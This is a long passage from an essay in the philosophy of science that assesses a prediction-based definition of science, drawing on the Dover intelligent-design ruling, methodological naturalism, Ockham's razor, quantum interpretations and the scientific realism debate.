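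He also ruled that intelligent design is not science, for three reasons, each of which he considered sufficient. In the passage reproduced by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he wrote that intelligent design breaks the "centuries-old ground rules of science" by allowing supernatural causes, that it rests on a false choice in which any problem for evolution counts as evidence for design, and that scientists had refuted its attacks on evolution.

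The judge took his defense of the ground rules largely from expert witnesses. They argued that scientists have limited themselves to natural causes since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that this convention helped free them from religious authority. They also argued that a supernatural answer stops research, because people who accept it have no reason to keep looking. Michael Behe, a biochemist who testified for the school board, conceded that astrology would count as science under his looser definition of science.

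Jennings agrees that "God did it" stops research, but says this is because it makes no predictions. The judge's wording gives him some support, since the ruling repeatedly pairs "natural" with "testable". Requiring claims to be testable already excludes untestable ones, so also requiring them to be natural makes a difference only for claims that are both supernatural and testable, such as the claim that prayer reduces complications after surgery. Under a strict rule of naturalism, the bypass trial could not have been a scientific test of divine help.

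The ruling's other two grounds don't depend on a rule of naturalism. Behe had argued that evolution could not have assembled some biological systems step by step because they are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they stop working if they lose any part. One of his examples was the chain of reactions that makes blood clot. Kenneth Miller, a biologist who testified for the parents, cited studies showing that whale and dolphin blood clots without one part of the chain, and puffer fish blood clots without three. Behe's argument therefore failed as an ordinary scientific claim.

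That failure did not refute a designer, since Behe's argument tested evolution, not design. But the witnesses for design would not say who the designer was or how it worked, so nobody knew what evidence to look for. Jennings compares design to the ether, because physicists could not imagine a light wave without a medium, just as some people cannot imagine a complex organ without a designer. In both cases, the extra assumption led to no new predictions. Evolutionary biologists, by contrast, have used their model to predict where to find particular fossils. Jennings can therefore rank intelligent design well below evolution without a rule against the supernatural.

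Some people who criticized intelligent design's opponents also disliked the first ground. In *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones*, Koperski faults the philosopher Robert Pennock, who testified for the parents, for relying on repudiated claims about naturalism to call intelligent design pseudoscience.

### A believer's case for the rule

In *Why methodological naturalism?*, Halvorson (2014) argues that believers in God have their own reasons to want the rule of naturalism, which people often defend as a compromise between science and religion. He starts from the aim of science, which he takes to be explaining many different phenomena by bringing them under general patterns, usually laws of nature or mathematical models in physics.

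A term such as "mass" belongs in a theory because laws connect it to the theory's other terms. Believers think that God chose the laws of nature and need not obey them, so no law can connect "God" to anything else. They also should not expect equations to represent God the way equations represent a gravitational field. Halvorson compares the universe to a building whose blueprint scientists are trying to reconstruct. Believers should not expect to find God in a physical theory, just as no one expects to find the architect in a blueprint.

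Critics reply that if God does act in the world, the rule will make scientists miss part of the truth. Halvorson answers by comparing scientists to early farmers, who gave up some chances to gather wild food but gained a systematic way of producing food. Scientists likewise give up some truths. For example, no physicist minds lacking a theory of what Halvorson ate for breakfast.

He also finds a problem for intelligent design, whose supporters seem to need a general principle that every irreducibly complex thing has an intelligent cause. If that principle is a law of nature, it covers only things subject to natural laws, so finding an irreducibly complex organ would be evidence of a created designer, not of the creator.

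Halvorson's argument works well for single, free acts of God, which form no pattern, but not for supernatural causes with regular effects. If complications had fallen from 51 to 41 percent whenever the three religious communities prayed, researchers could have varied the number of people praying, measured the change, and used it to forecast results at other hospitals without an equation for God. Economists similarly forecast the demand for bread without a law that governs each shopper. The argument also depends on a particular idea of God, and gives no reason to exclude a ghost or a planetary influence that always acts the same way. For free acts of God, Halvorson's reason is close to Jennings's, because an act that fits no general pattern can't be used to make predictions.

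### A rule that evidence could overturn

In *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman defend methodological naturalism as a provisional policy. On their view, scientists look for natural causes because natural explanations have a long record of success and supernatural ones a long record of failure, and extraordinary evidence could change the policy. In the version that the Dover judge adopted, the limit to natural causes is part of what "science" means, so no discovery could remove it.

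Their precedent is the 1775 decision by the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion machines. Physicists had not yet worked out the laws of thermodynamics, which such machines would violate. But inventors had claimed success many times, none of their devices had survived inspection, and the inspections took a lot of time. The academy therefore had good reason to stop, though a working machine would have justified reopening the question.

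Supporters of the fixed rule fear that admitting one miracle would make every experiment worthless. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that "if one miracle can occur, there is no limit". Boudry and colleagues reply by imagining that the bypass trial had succeeded, and that later trials showed prayer to work only if the Catholic Church had approved the words and a priest had baptized the patient. Physicists would have much to rethink, but chemists could still weigh their samples as before. If a god interfered with everything, reliable experiments would be impossible whatever rule scientists adopted. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that no "god, angel, or devil" would disturb his experiments, and justified the assumption by his success with it.

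Boudry and colleagues also find an inconsistency among some supporters of the fixed rule, who say that scientists cannot test supernatural explanations but also point out how often such explanations have failed. An explanation can fail a test only if it could have passed. In a later article, Boudry calls the supposed neutrality of science toward the supernatural a "politically convenient fiction", which allowed supporters of intelligent design to complain that scientists had excluded God unfairly.

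Halvorson objects that the past success of natural explanations proves little, because people change the meaning of "natural" to suit whatever theory succeeds. Boudry and colleagues define the supernatural as whatever has its basis outside the realm of impersonal matter and energy in space and time. Halvorson points out that photons have no mass or definite location, and that some physicists are considering theories in which space and time themselves arise from something else, yet nobody calls these things supernatural. His objection weakens the claim that natural explanations always succeed. But historians can still compare the records of narrower groups of models, such as those in which gods cause disease and those in which germs do, without a general definition of "natural".

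Jennings could use such records too, since his ranking doesn't help anyone decide which new claims to test. The bypass trial cost $2.4 million, according to Relias Media. After enough failures of the same kind, a funding agency can reasonably spend its money elsewhere, as the Paris academy stopped examining perpetual-motion machines.

The physicist Sean Carroll objects to putting naturalism into the definition of science. *What Is Science?* (Preposterous Universe, 2013) begins with a lexicographer who lives in a country where all taxis are yellow and all other cars are blue. She defines taxis as yellow cars. Her readers travel abroad, see green taxis, and insist they aren't taxis. Carroll thinks that people who write naturalism into the definition of science make the same mistake. Current theories contain nothing supernatural because scientists found that natural explanations fit the data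 best, and if a supposedly supernatural event occurred, real scientists would investigate it.

### Timetables, theorems and beetles

Jennings's reliance on prediction could be a mistake of the same kind, if some things that predict are not science or some sciences do not predict. A railway timetable is simple and consistent, and can be reliable, but unlike a scientific model, it has staff working to make it come true. Suppose a passenger keeps records for a year and finds that the 8:15 usually leaves at 8:19. This is a model in Jennings's sense, and it predicts better than the timetable. Few people would call it science, but nothing in the definition excludes it.

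Jennings can answer that everyday knowledge and science differ only in degree. He calls a road map a model, and suggests asking a sheep farmer to check a model of sheep farming. Carroll also accepts a broad definition, which covers history because historians weigh possibilities against evidence. The answer is reasonable, but it means Jennings has defined good empirical inquiry in general, and the work done in laboratories and observatories is only part of that.

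The definition excludes mathematics, as Jennings and Carroll both intend. Mathematicians judge a system by whether it is consistent, not by whether it matches the world. Their theorems can still contribute to predictions. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that no route through Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. From this, one could predict that a walker who tried would fail, assuming the map of the bridges was correct. The map is the model that observation can test, and Euler's proof connects it to the prediction.

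Taxonomy, the classification of living things, is a harder case. A biologist who describes a new species of beetle has not obviously predicted anything, but most people would call the work science. Some classifications do support predictions. Someone who identifies an unfamiliar animal as a whale can expect it to breathe air and suckle its young, while someone who classifies it only as a sea animal can expect much less. Jennings includes this work in his account of knowledge, which he divides into forming useful concepts, such as "dog", and building and testing models. He judges concepts by how much they help with the models. But his one-sentence definition of science mentions only the models, and a careful description of one beetle, or a catalog of stars, at most contributes to a model that someone else builds.

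### Astrologers and failed astronomers

Some astrological forecasts are no better than the null model because they are so vague. A forecast that someone will face a challenge this month, for example, would fit almost any month. But a forecast of a marriage on a particular date is as definite as an astronomer's prediction, and Jennings can exclude it only because such forecasts are not reliable. By that standard, he would also have to exclude Le Verrier's work on Vulcan, a planet nobody ever found. He could count that work as science because Le Verrier was trying to make reliable predictions, but the astrologer may have been trying just as hard.

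Larry Laudan thought that every attempt to draw this line would run into such trouble. In his 1983 essay "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem", he argued that a proper criterion would have to pick out features that all sciences share and nothing else has, and that the activities people call sciences are too varied for that. Popper's criterion, for example, makes belief in a flat Earth scientific, because observations can refute it. Laudan had already applied this reasoning to creationism in his reply to an Arkansas judge who ruled in 1982 that it was not science. He argued that creationists' claims about the age of the Earth were testable and had failed the tests. He wanted people to ask whether the evidence supports a claim instead of whether it is scientific.

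Jennings's ranking suits Laudan's question, but Jennings still wants to separate science from non-science, and he uses error control to do it. Error control distinguishes Le Verrier from the astrologer better than the definition does. Astronomers could discover Le Verrier's mistake by searching for Vulcan, and they did. An astrologer who remembers the successful forecasts and forgets the others has no way of discovering a mistake.

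The standard can also count against work by respected scientists. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, n-rays, which he and his colleagues detected by judging small changes in the brightness of a faint light. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed. The observers kept reporting the same measurements. Jennings calls the case an archetype of self-delusion. The bypass trial was much better science than Blondlot's work, even though it tested a supernatural claim, because it assigned patients at random and its nurses did not know the assignments.

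Error control does not meet Laudan's demand for features that belong to science alone. Accountants and aircraft mechanics also check one another's work, and Jennings praises programmers who publish their code so that others can find faults. Error control also comes in degrees, and its standards change. Galileo never ran a blind analysis, and a modern journal might reject some of his experiments. Jennings could combine error control with prediction, which would exclude most accountancy, but the passenger who carefully records train departures would still count as doing science.

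A gradual boundary is less useful in court, where a judge has to answer yes or no. But a public school in the United States does not violate the Constitution merely by teaching a poor theory. Before considering whether intelligent design was science, the Dover judge had found that the school board's policy endorsed a religious view.

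## What if two models predict exactly the same observations?

Suppose a designer guided every mutation in the history of life in a way nobody could ever detect. A biologist who believes this expects the same fossils and DNA as one who leaves the designer out. Jennings can rank intelligent design below evolution when supporters of intelligent design predict less, but here the predictions are identical.

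Two models are empirically equivalent if they give the same predictions for every possible observation, including those that nobody will ever make. Jennings calls such models scientifically equivalent. He uses "effective equivalence" for the weaker case in which two models agree only over a certain range, as Newton's mechanics and special relativity do for slow bodies. According to relativity, the speed of an airliner flying at 250 meters per second slows the clocks on board by a fraction of

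½ × v²/c² = ½ × (250 / 3×10⁸)² ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹³

Over a ten-hour flight this adds up to about 12 billionths of a second, which an atomic clock can measure but a passenger's watch can't.

It is harder to know that two models will agree on everything. Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws work equally well whether the whole solar system is at rest in it or drifting steadily. For a long time these looked like two equivalent models. Then physicists came to think that light travels through an ether at rest, so Michelson and Morley could look for the drift. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that equivalence is always provisional, because predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions, which scientists keep changing. Their argument has less force against a model built to copy all of another model's predictions.

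### One theory in two notations

Jennings's harmless example comes from quantum mechanics. Physicists can represent the state of a simple system as an arrow with two components, and each possible result of a measurement as another arrow. To find the probability of a result, they multiply the matching components, add the products and square the sum. If the state is (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (1, 0), the probability is

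(0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0)² = 0.36

Now turn both arrows through a right angle. The state becomes (−0.8, 0.6), the result becomes (0, 1), and the probability is

(−0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1)² = 0.36

All the components have changed, but the prediction is the same. This is a simple example of a unitary transformation, which can make the mathematics look completely different without affecting any prediction. Jennings suggests that such models are not really different. They resemble two maps of Vancouver, one with north at the top and the other with south. Neither map contradicts the other, so a driver can use whichever is more convenient.

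### A world made with a false past

Other equivalent models do contradict each other. In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Gosse tried to reconcile geology with a literal reading of Genesis in a book called *Omphalos*, the Greek word for navel. He argued that anything God created fully formed would show signs of a past it never had. A new tree would have rings, and Adam would have a navel although he had no mother. Likewise, a new Earth would contain the fossils of animals that had never lived.

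Hardly anyone on either side accepted this. Gosse's friend Charles Kingsley, the author of *The Water-Babies*, refused to review the book. In a letter that Jennings reproduces, Kingsley told Gosse that his conscience revolted, not his reason, and that he could not believe God had written on the rocks "one enormous and superfluous lie for all mankind". His objection works only for people who believe in an honest creator, so geologists need a different objection.

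In 1991 members of an online discussion group parodied the idea that the world was created 6,000 years ago by saying it was created last Thursday, complete with everyone's memories and with starlight already on its way. Any evidence that fits a creation 6,000 years ago also fits one last Thursday.

Jennings writes that Gosse's hypothesis makes all the same predictions as an old Earth, and also that it has no predictive power. These seemingly conflicting claims fit different versions of the hypothesis. The second fits a vague version, in which God made the world recently with some misleading appearance. The rocks could then have looked like anything, so this version ranks no higher than the null model. In 2006 paleontologists reported discovering *Tiktaalik*, an animal partway between a fish and a four-legged land animal. They had used evolution and geology to work out which rocks might contain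 such a fossil, and the vague version gave nobody a reason to look there.

In the exact version, God made the world precisely as if it were old. Only this version makes the same predictions as the old Earth model. Someone who believed it would have searched the same rocks, but only after working out what evolution would have left in them. Jennings rejects it because it adds an assumption, the date of creation, without adding any predictions.

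### Is simplicity still evidence?

Overfitting gave Jennings a good reason to prefer a smooth curve to a complicated one, but it gives no reason to reject a false past, because an assumption that doesn't affect the predictions leaves the curve unchanged. Suppose the physicist who fitted a straight line to ten points also assumes that the world began last Thursday. The line doesn't change, and its average squared misfit on ten new points is still 12. Someone could count the date of creation as a third adjustable quantity and add 2 to the line's score on Akaike's criterion, but that penalty is meant to correct for fitting random errors, and adding the date doesn't make the line fit them any more closely.

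The Bayesian argument doesn't help either. Astronomers' observations favored relativity over its Newtonian rival because they were more probable under relativity. A real past and a perfect imitation give every observation the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 in favor of a real past will stay at 100 to 1, whatever geologists find.

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four reasons to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Huemer finds that none of them favors the simpler side in the philosophical disputes used as examples, such as whether the mind is entirely physical. The four reasons also give us little more reason to reject the theory that the apparent past never happened.

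The success of science gives little reason to believe the simpler of two equivalent models. Scientists prefer simple theories and have discovered a great deal, which could suggest that simplicity is probably a sign of truth. But people know of these successes mainly from predictions that came true. Nobody has ever been able to check a choice between two equivalent models, so such choices have no record of success.

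Another reason is that there is a simplest theory but no most complicated one. A map could have one invisible unicorn at each intersection, or two, or any number. Since the probabilities of all these maps can't add up to more than 1, they must eventually become tiny as the number of unicorns grows. But they don't have to fall from the start. Someone could give a probability of 0.1 to the map with no unicorns, 0.6 to the map with one at each intersection, and share the remaining 0.3 among all the others.

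There are also more complicated theories than simple ones, so each complicated theory may deserve a smaller share of the probability. This counts against the specific theory that the world was created last Thursday. Suppose someone gives a probability of one-half to a real past and spreads the other half evenly over the roughly 2.2 million days in the last 6,000 years on which the world could have been created. Last Thursday then gets about 1 in 4.4 million, but the general claim that the past is false still has a probability of one-half.

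Huemer prefers the fourth reason, which is that simpler theories usually make sharper predictions. If a lamp and a computer shut off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than a burned-out bulb and a separate crash, because a power failure would stop both at once. If the owner instead comes home after six months away and finds them both off, the two separate faults are more probable, because they could have happened at any time in those six months, while the power would have to be out when the owner returns. The power failure is the simpler explanation in both cases, but its simplicity helps only in the first, where it makes a sharper prediction. Equivalent models make equally sharp predictions, so this reason can't favor the simpler one.

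Huemer admits that someone may find a fifth reason, but for now the argument leaves Jennings without evidence that a false past is less likely than a real one. Sober's general view leads to the same result. According to Steel's (2016) review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober holds that parsimony is not an end in itself and needs support from some independent standard. The two main candidates are how probable a theory makes the evidence and how accurately it predicts, and equivalent models tie on both.

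### Leaving a claim out and denying it

Jennings needs much less justification if he only wants to leave the extra claim out, which Sober calls the razor of silence. Sober (2018) explains in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that this razor is safe because dropping a claim never makes a model less probable. Denying the claim, which is the razor of denial, is riskier. If A is the model and B is the extra claim, the rules of probability don't guarantee that "A and not B" is more probable than "A and B".

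Sober's *Parsimony* illustrates the difference by counting causes. An event is more likely to have at least one cause than at least two, but it may not be more likely to have exactly one than exactly two. Suppose the police know from experience that 30 percent of burglaries of a certain kind involve one burglar, 50 percent two, and 20 percent three or more. They can be sure that at least one person broke in. If they conclude that only one did, because one would be enough, they will be wrong 70 percent of the time.

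Scientists have used both razors. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier used the razor of denial when he argued, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if chemists could explain everything without phlogiston, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. Jennings is more careful about the ether, writing that Einstein showed the hypothesis had no predictive power but did not prove that the ether did not exist.

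Jennings's definition justifies only the razor of silence, which means leaving out an unnecessary assumption without denying it. The definition excludes assumptions that add no predictions, which rules out both the claim that the world began last Thursday and the claim that it didn't.

A geologist could predict the next fossil just as well by saying only that the rocks look as if dinosaurs had lived, so a strict razor of silence would drop the claim that dinosaurs lived along with the claim that the past is false. Jennings could answer that the geologist's model already includes a real past, and that starting the world on a particular Thursday takes an extra assumption. That may show which model is shorter to state, but by Huemer's argument it doesn't show which is true.

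Jennings has a better answer in the word "reliably" in the definition. Anyone who believes the world began last Thursday must also believe that nobody did an experiment before then, so the eclipse records and drug trials are fake and no law of physics has been tested for more than a few days. That person could make the same predictions as everyone else but would have lost the reason for trusting them. The world might still have begun last Thursday, but nobody could use the record of science to argue for it.

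### Many worlds and the collapse of the wave function

Physicists face a similar choice in quantum mechanics, where people who agree on how to calculate the results of experiments disagree about what exists. They describe a system by its wave function, and use an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926 to work out how the wave function changes. Suppose that a particle can go to the left or to the right, and that its wave function is

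0.6 (left) + 0.8 (right)

The squares of these numbers give the probabilities of finding it on each side, 36 and 64 percent. If physicists apply the equation to the particle and a detector together, they get

0.6 (left, detector shows "left") + 0.8 (right, detector shows "right")

But anyone who looks at the detector sees only one result. In most textbooks, the wave function "collapses" when someone makes a measurement, so that one term disappears. This rule is no part of Schrödinger's equation. Critics of the Copenhagen interpretation, the approach that grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, complain that it avoids explaining exactly what a measurement is, according to Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*

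In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping both terms. The observer then becomes part of the wave function. One version of the observer sees "left", another sees "right", and each seems to be in a world with a single result.

Jennings calls these many worlds an extra assumption with no testable consequences, and removes them. He treats them like a "theistic interpretation" that he made up for comparison, in which God chooses the result of every measurement but lets people predict only the probabilities. Everett's defenders reply that they have added nothing. They keep the equation, and the other worlds follow if nothing interrupts it. In their view, the extra assumption is the collapse. The verdict depends on what one counts:

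| What one counts | With collapse | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for how the wave function changes | Two: the equation and the collapse | One: the equation |
| Worlds | One | An enormous number |
| Kinds of world | One | One |

Jennings measures simplicity by the number of assumptions, not the number of things. By that standard, he should not have ruled against many worlds so quickly. A single equation can imply many worlds, just as a single law of gravity covers many stars.

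Some philosophers would change Ockham's razor to count only fundamental things. Everett's defenders could then argue that the wave function is fundamental and the worlds are only patterns in it, so the number of worlds doesn't matter. Baron and Tallant (2018) object that this revised razor does not match how scientists choose theories.

Many worlds also has trouble with probability. If both results happen, it isn't obvious why anyone should expect "right" 64 percent of the time. Someone who simply counted the two branches would expect 50 percent. Suppose that physicists repeat the measurement 100 times and find the particle on the right 64 times. The likelihood ratio in favor of the usual rule over branch counting is

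(0.64⁶⁴ × 0.36³⁶) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 53

Many worlds therefore matches the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics only if its supporters can justify the usual rule for probabilities. In 1999, Deutsch tried to derive the rule from principles of rational choice, but critics dispute whether he succeeded. If the rule is a separate assumption, many worlds has two assumptions, the equation and the rule. The version with collapse has two or three, depending on whether "the wave function collapses" and "these are the probabilities" count as one assumption or two.

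The razor of silence removes both disputed claims, so this count is unnecessary. Physicists can use the wave function to calculate probabilities and, after each measurement, start again from the result they saw. They needn't say whether the other term vanished or continued in another world. Jennings recommends roughly this approach. In Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article, the theorist Ladina Hausmann favors such a view because it does not require her to "assume anything beyond how we use the quantum state in practice". But the razor doesn't entitle Jennings to say that there is only one world, or Everett's followers to say that there are many.

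### Rivals that experiments can separate

Some of the alternatives predict different observations. In the 1980s physicists proposed changing Schrödinger's equation so that wave functions occasionally collapse by themselves. In the best-known version, a single particle's wave function collapses about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years, so ordinary experiments on a few particles would show nothing unusual. In a detector with 10²³ particles, a collapse would happen about every ten-millionth of a second, so nobody would see the detector show two results at once.

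These theories make different predictions from the standard equation. Researchers can test them by trying to keep larger and larger objects in a combination of states, or by looking for the slight heating that the collapses should cause. According to Gibney, experiments have so far found no evidence for a change to the equation. Jennings can rank these theories by how well they predict observations, without appealing to parsimony.

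In other cases physicists disagree about whether two models are equivalent. David Bohm proposed in 1952 that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Bohm's supporters say his theory gives the standard predictions, but in 2025 physicists who measured how fast particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speed did not fit the theory. Even many worlds and a real collapse may predict different observations in principle. In 1985 Deutsch described an experiment that would completely undo a measurement, including the observer's memory of the result, and check whether both terms were still there. Nobody can yet do this with a human observer, so for now the two models are at least effectively equivalent.

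### What physicists believe

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited people attending an anniversary meeting on the German island of Heligoland. More than 1,100 replied. They chose the interpretation they thought best:

| Interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
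| Epistemic (the wave function describes only information) | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's guiding wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | about 4% |
| Relational (quantum states describe only relations between systems) | 4% |
| A written answer | 16% |

According to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*, some respondents rejected all the options in their written answers or said no interpretation is needed. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to take part.

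Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Nearly half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, compared with 33 percent of the theorists and 20 percent of those who had done research on the philosophy or foundations of quantum theory. Even the Copenhagen supporters disagreed about the wave function: 29 percent thought it represents something real, while 63 percent thought it is only information about probabilities. One supporter, the philosopher Décio Krause, called Copenhagen "the simplest we have", and many of Everett's followers say the same about his interpretation.

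These disagreements don't stop physicists from making the same calculations, which supports Jennings's view that they can do science without settling what lies behind the mathematics. But 86 percent of respondents thought it valuable to try to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way. One reason to agree is that an assumption that adds no predictions to a finished model can still help someone find a new test. In the 1960s John Bell, who had been struck by Bohm's theory, asked whether any theory that gives particles definite properties could avoid the instantaneous influences between distant particles found in Bohm's. The answer led to experiments showing that particles cannot both have definite properties before anyone measures them and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Jennings can accept this, because he lets scientists get their ideas from anywhere, including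 dreams. He would leave Bohm's guiding wave out of the model afterward if it still added no predictions.

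## Does the definition really avoid questions about reality and truth?

Jennings thinks his definition lets scientists leave open whether things like Bohm's guiding wave exist. In *The Scientific Method*, he writes that the definition sidesteps what the real world "ultimately is" and "even the nature of truth itself". Whether he is right depends on what people have to believe when they use a model.

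### Electrons and oil drops

In 1909 Robert Millikan began measuring the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil between two metal plates. He could see the drops through a small telescope, but not the electrons on them. The charge on every drop was a whole-number multiple of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which he took to be the charge of one electron. Philosophers disagree about what such an experiment shows:

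- Scientific realists think that Millikan measured a property of something real. In their view, science aims at theories that are true about unobservable things as well as observable ones.
- Strict instrumentalists deny that theories describe unobservable things at all. For them, a sentence about electrons is a tool for predicting what drops and meters will do, and is no more true or false than a hammer is.
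- Others decline to say. Electrons may or may not exist, and a physicist can predict the behavior of the drops without deciding.
- Constructive empiricists, who follow Bas van Fraassen, think that sentences about electrons are literally true or false. But they hold that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and that someone who accepts a theory has to believe only that much.

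The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen's view concerns the aim of science, not what individuals should believe. A physicist may believe in electrons, but this belief goes beyond what science requires. Van Fraassen describes Millikan as filling in a number the theory had left open.

Van Fraassen needs a line between what people can observe and what they can't, and he draws it at the unaided senses. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because an astronaut who went there would see them. He doesn't count a paramecium, a single-celled animal, because someone looking into a microscope sees only an image. People can trust the reflection of a tree in a pond because they can also look at the tree, but nobody can check the microscope's image by looking at the paramecium directly.

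The philosopher Ian Hacking objected with the example of a machine that makes the same grid in smaller and smaller sizes, until nobody can see it without a microscope. Several kinds of microscope, working on unrelated physical principles, then show the grid the machine was supposed to make. Hacking thought it unreasonable to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that Hacking had assumed the point in dispute, that the machine really made the tiny grid. The reply is consistent, but it requires him to stay neutral about whether a machine that works at every visible size also works at sizes just too small to see.

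### Where Jennings stands

In *On the Nature of Science*, Jennings calls his view instrumentalism, but he is not a strict instrumentalist. He writes that a model is not reality but "at best, an image of it". An image, unlike a tool such as a hammer, can be accurate or inaccurate. Jennings opens *The Scientific Method* with the problem of getting reliable information about "the real world, whatever the real world may be", and later says that people judge scientific models by how well the models "mirror reality".

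The opening is compatible with Jennings's claim to sidestep the question, because someone can assume that a world exists outside the mind without knowing what it ultimately consists of. The phrase "mirror reality" is harder to reconcile with that claim. If scientists judge models by how well they mirror reality, a correct prediction is only evidence that a model is good, whereas under the definition correct predictions are what make it good. Jennings probably means the same thing by mirroring reality and predicting correctly, since he goes on to rank theories of motion by the accuracy of their predictions. But then "mirror" is misleading, because a model could predict every observation and still be wrong about what causes them.

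Jennings is therefore closest to the people who decline to say. Like van Fraassen, he lets scientists use a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes. But he draws the line between observations and models in a different place, because he defines an observation as sensory input. He says that whether a visual impression is of a dog or a cat is already interpretation. By that definition, even dogs are part of a model. Van Fraassen accepts that dogs exist, and thinks that sense impressions, as separate things that people observe, are inventions of "armchair psychology".

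Jennings has an advantage over constructive empiricists when theories are known to be imperfect. The philosopher Richard Healey pointed out that scientists accept many theories they know are wrong about some observable things. A constructive empiricist has to answer that scientists accept such theories only to a degree. Jennings doesn't need this qualification, because he expects every model to be approximate.

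### Does removing reality add an assumption?

The earlier paper also contains an argument for believing in a world outside the mind. Jennings reasons as follows:

1. Observations would be the same whether or not an objective world lay behind them.
2. Only parsimony can therefore decide between a model with such a world and a model without one.
3. The Earth and planets are already real in most models of them, including Ptolemy's and Copernicus's.
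4. Removing their reality takes an extra assumption, so parsimony favors keeping it.

He compares this with the claim that the world began last Thursday, which denies that anything before that day was real. Moving the date to the present would leave nothing real. He thinks parsimony rules out both claims for the same reason.

Jennings's argument has some force against people who assert that nothing exists outside the mind, because they do make an extra claim. It fails against people who decline to say, because they are using Sober's razor of silence, which never makes a model less probable. Someone who believes only that everything will look as Copernicus's model implies accepts less than the full model. Jennings's argument depends on counting words or steps, when he should count commitments. "Everything will look as if the Earth orbits the Sun" commits a person to less than "the Earth orbits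 the Sun" does, even though it is a longer sentence.

Step 3 would also have protected the ether, which was as integral to nineteenth-century models of light as the planets were to Copernicus's astronomy. Yet Jennings treats the ether as an extra assumption, and he gives no rule for telling the integral parts of a model from the extras.

Jennings also does not hold to the conclusion. At the end of the same paper, he lists "the objective reality" with caloric, the ether and many worlds as metaphysical baggage that nobody should take too seriously. He also writes that realism combined with tentative models leads to "critical realism", although he had earlier contrasted critical realism with his own instrumentalism. The passages fit together best if he accepts a real world as a working assumption but distrusts every current account of what it is like. That position is coherent, but it is a cautious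 answer to the question of whether a real world exists, so it does not avoid the question.

### Would success be a miracle?

The main argument for also believing what theories say about unobservable things is that their predictions succeed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The cosmologist James Peebles writes that this agrees with scientists' intuition, and his paper *The physicists philosophy of physics* illustrates the point with the many unrelated ways of measuring the speed of light.

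In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau timed a beam of light over several kilometers and got a speed of about 315,000 kilometers per second. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch made purely electrical measurements, from which Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves should travel at about 311,000 kilometers per second. The two speeds should agree if light is an electromagnetic wave, and their agreement to within 2 percent would otherwise be luck.

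Van Fraassen replied that the success of current theories is no more surprising than the survival of well-adapted animals, since scientists discard the theories that fail. This explains why current theories have succeeded so far, but not why they keep succeeding. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right by luck, but that person should get only about half of the next ten right. Van Fraassen's fuller answer is that the surviving theories describe real regularities in what people can observe. A theory can describe those regularities correctly and still be wrong about what lies behind them. Realists ask why the regularities exist, but van Fraassen denies that every regularity must have an explanation.

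The argument also depends on what share of the theories scientists might propose are true. Suppose a true theory always passes a certain set of tests, while a false one passes only 5 percent of the time. If one in every 100 proposed theories is true, then 10,000 proposals will include 100 true theories, all of which pass, and 9,900 false ones, of which 495 pass. Only 100 of the 595 successful theories, or about 17 percent, are true, even though each false theory was unlikely to pass. Nobody knows the real proportions, so a theory's success does not by itself show that it is probably true.

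### Theories that worked and were abandoned

The main argument against realism is that many successful theories turned out to be wrong about what exists, so scientists will probably abandon the current ones too. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction, and Larry Laudan gave its best-known modern version in 1981. Maxwell, for example, took the agreement between the calculated speed of electromagnetic waves and the measured speed of light as evidence that light consists of waves in the ether, an idea physicists later abandoned.

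Laplace's work on sound is a good example. Newton had calculated the speed of sound from the pressure and density of air. With modern figures for air at the freezing point of water, his method gives

√(101,325 / 1.293) ≈ 280 meters per second

The measured speed is about 331. Laplace realized that a sound wave warms the air it compresses, which he attributed to the compression squeezing out caloric. Warmed air pushes back harder, so the sound travels faster. To correct Newton's figure, he multiplied it by the square root of the ratio between the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure and the heat needed at constant volume. That ratio is about 1.40, so

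280 × √1.40 ≈ 331 meters per second

The correction is right, although caloric does not exist.

Many realists answer that Laplace needed only the claim that compression warms the air too quickly for the heat to escape, which physicists still believe. In Jennings's terms, the caloric fluid was an idle assumption, and realists can restrict their belief to the assumptions that a theory's successful predictions depend on. But idle assumptions are much easier to identify in hindsight. Maxwell could not conceive of waves without a medium, so he would not have called the ether idle. A realist today has the same difficulty deciding which parts of quantum mechanics to believe.

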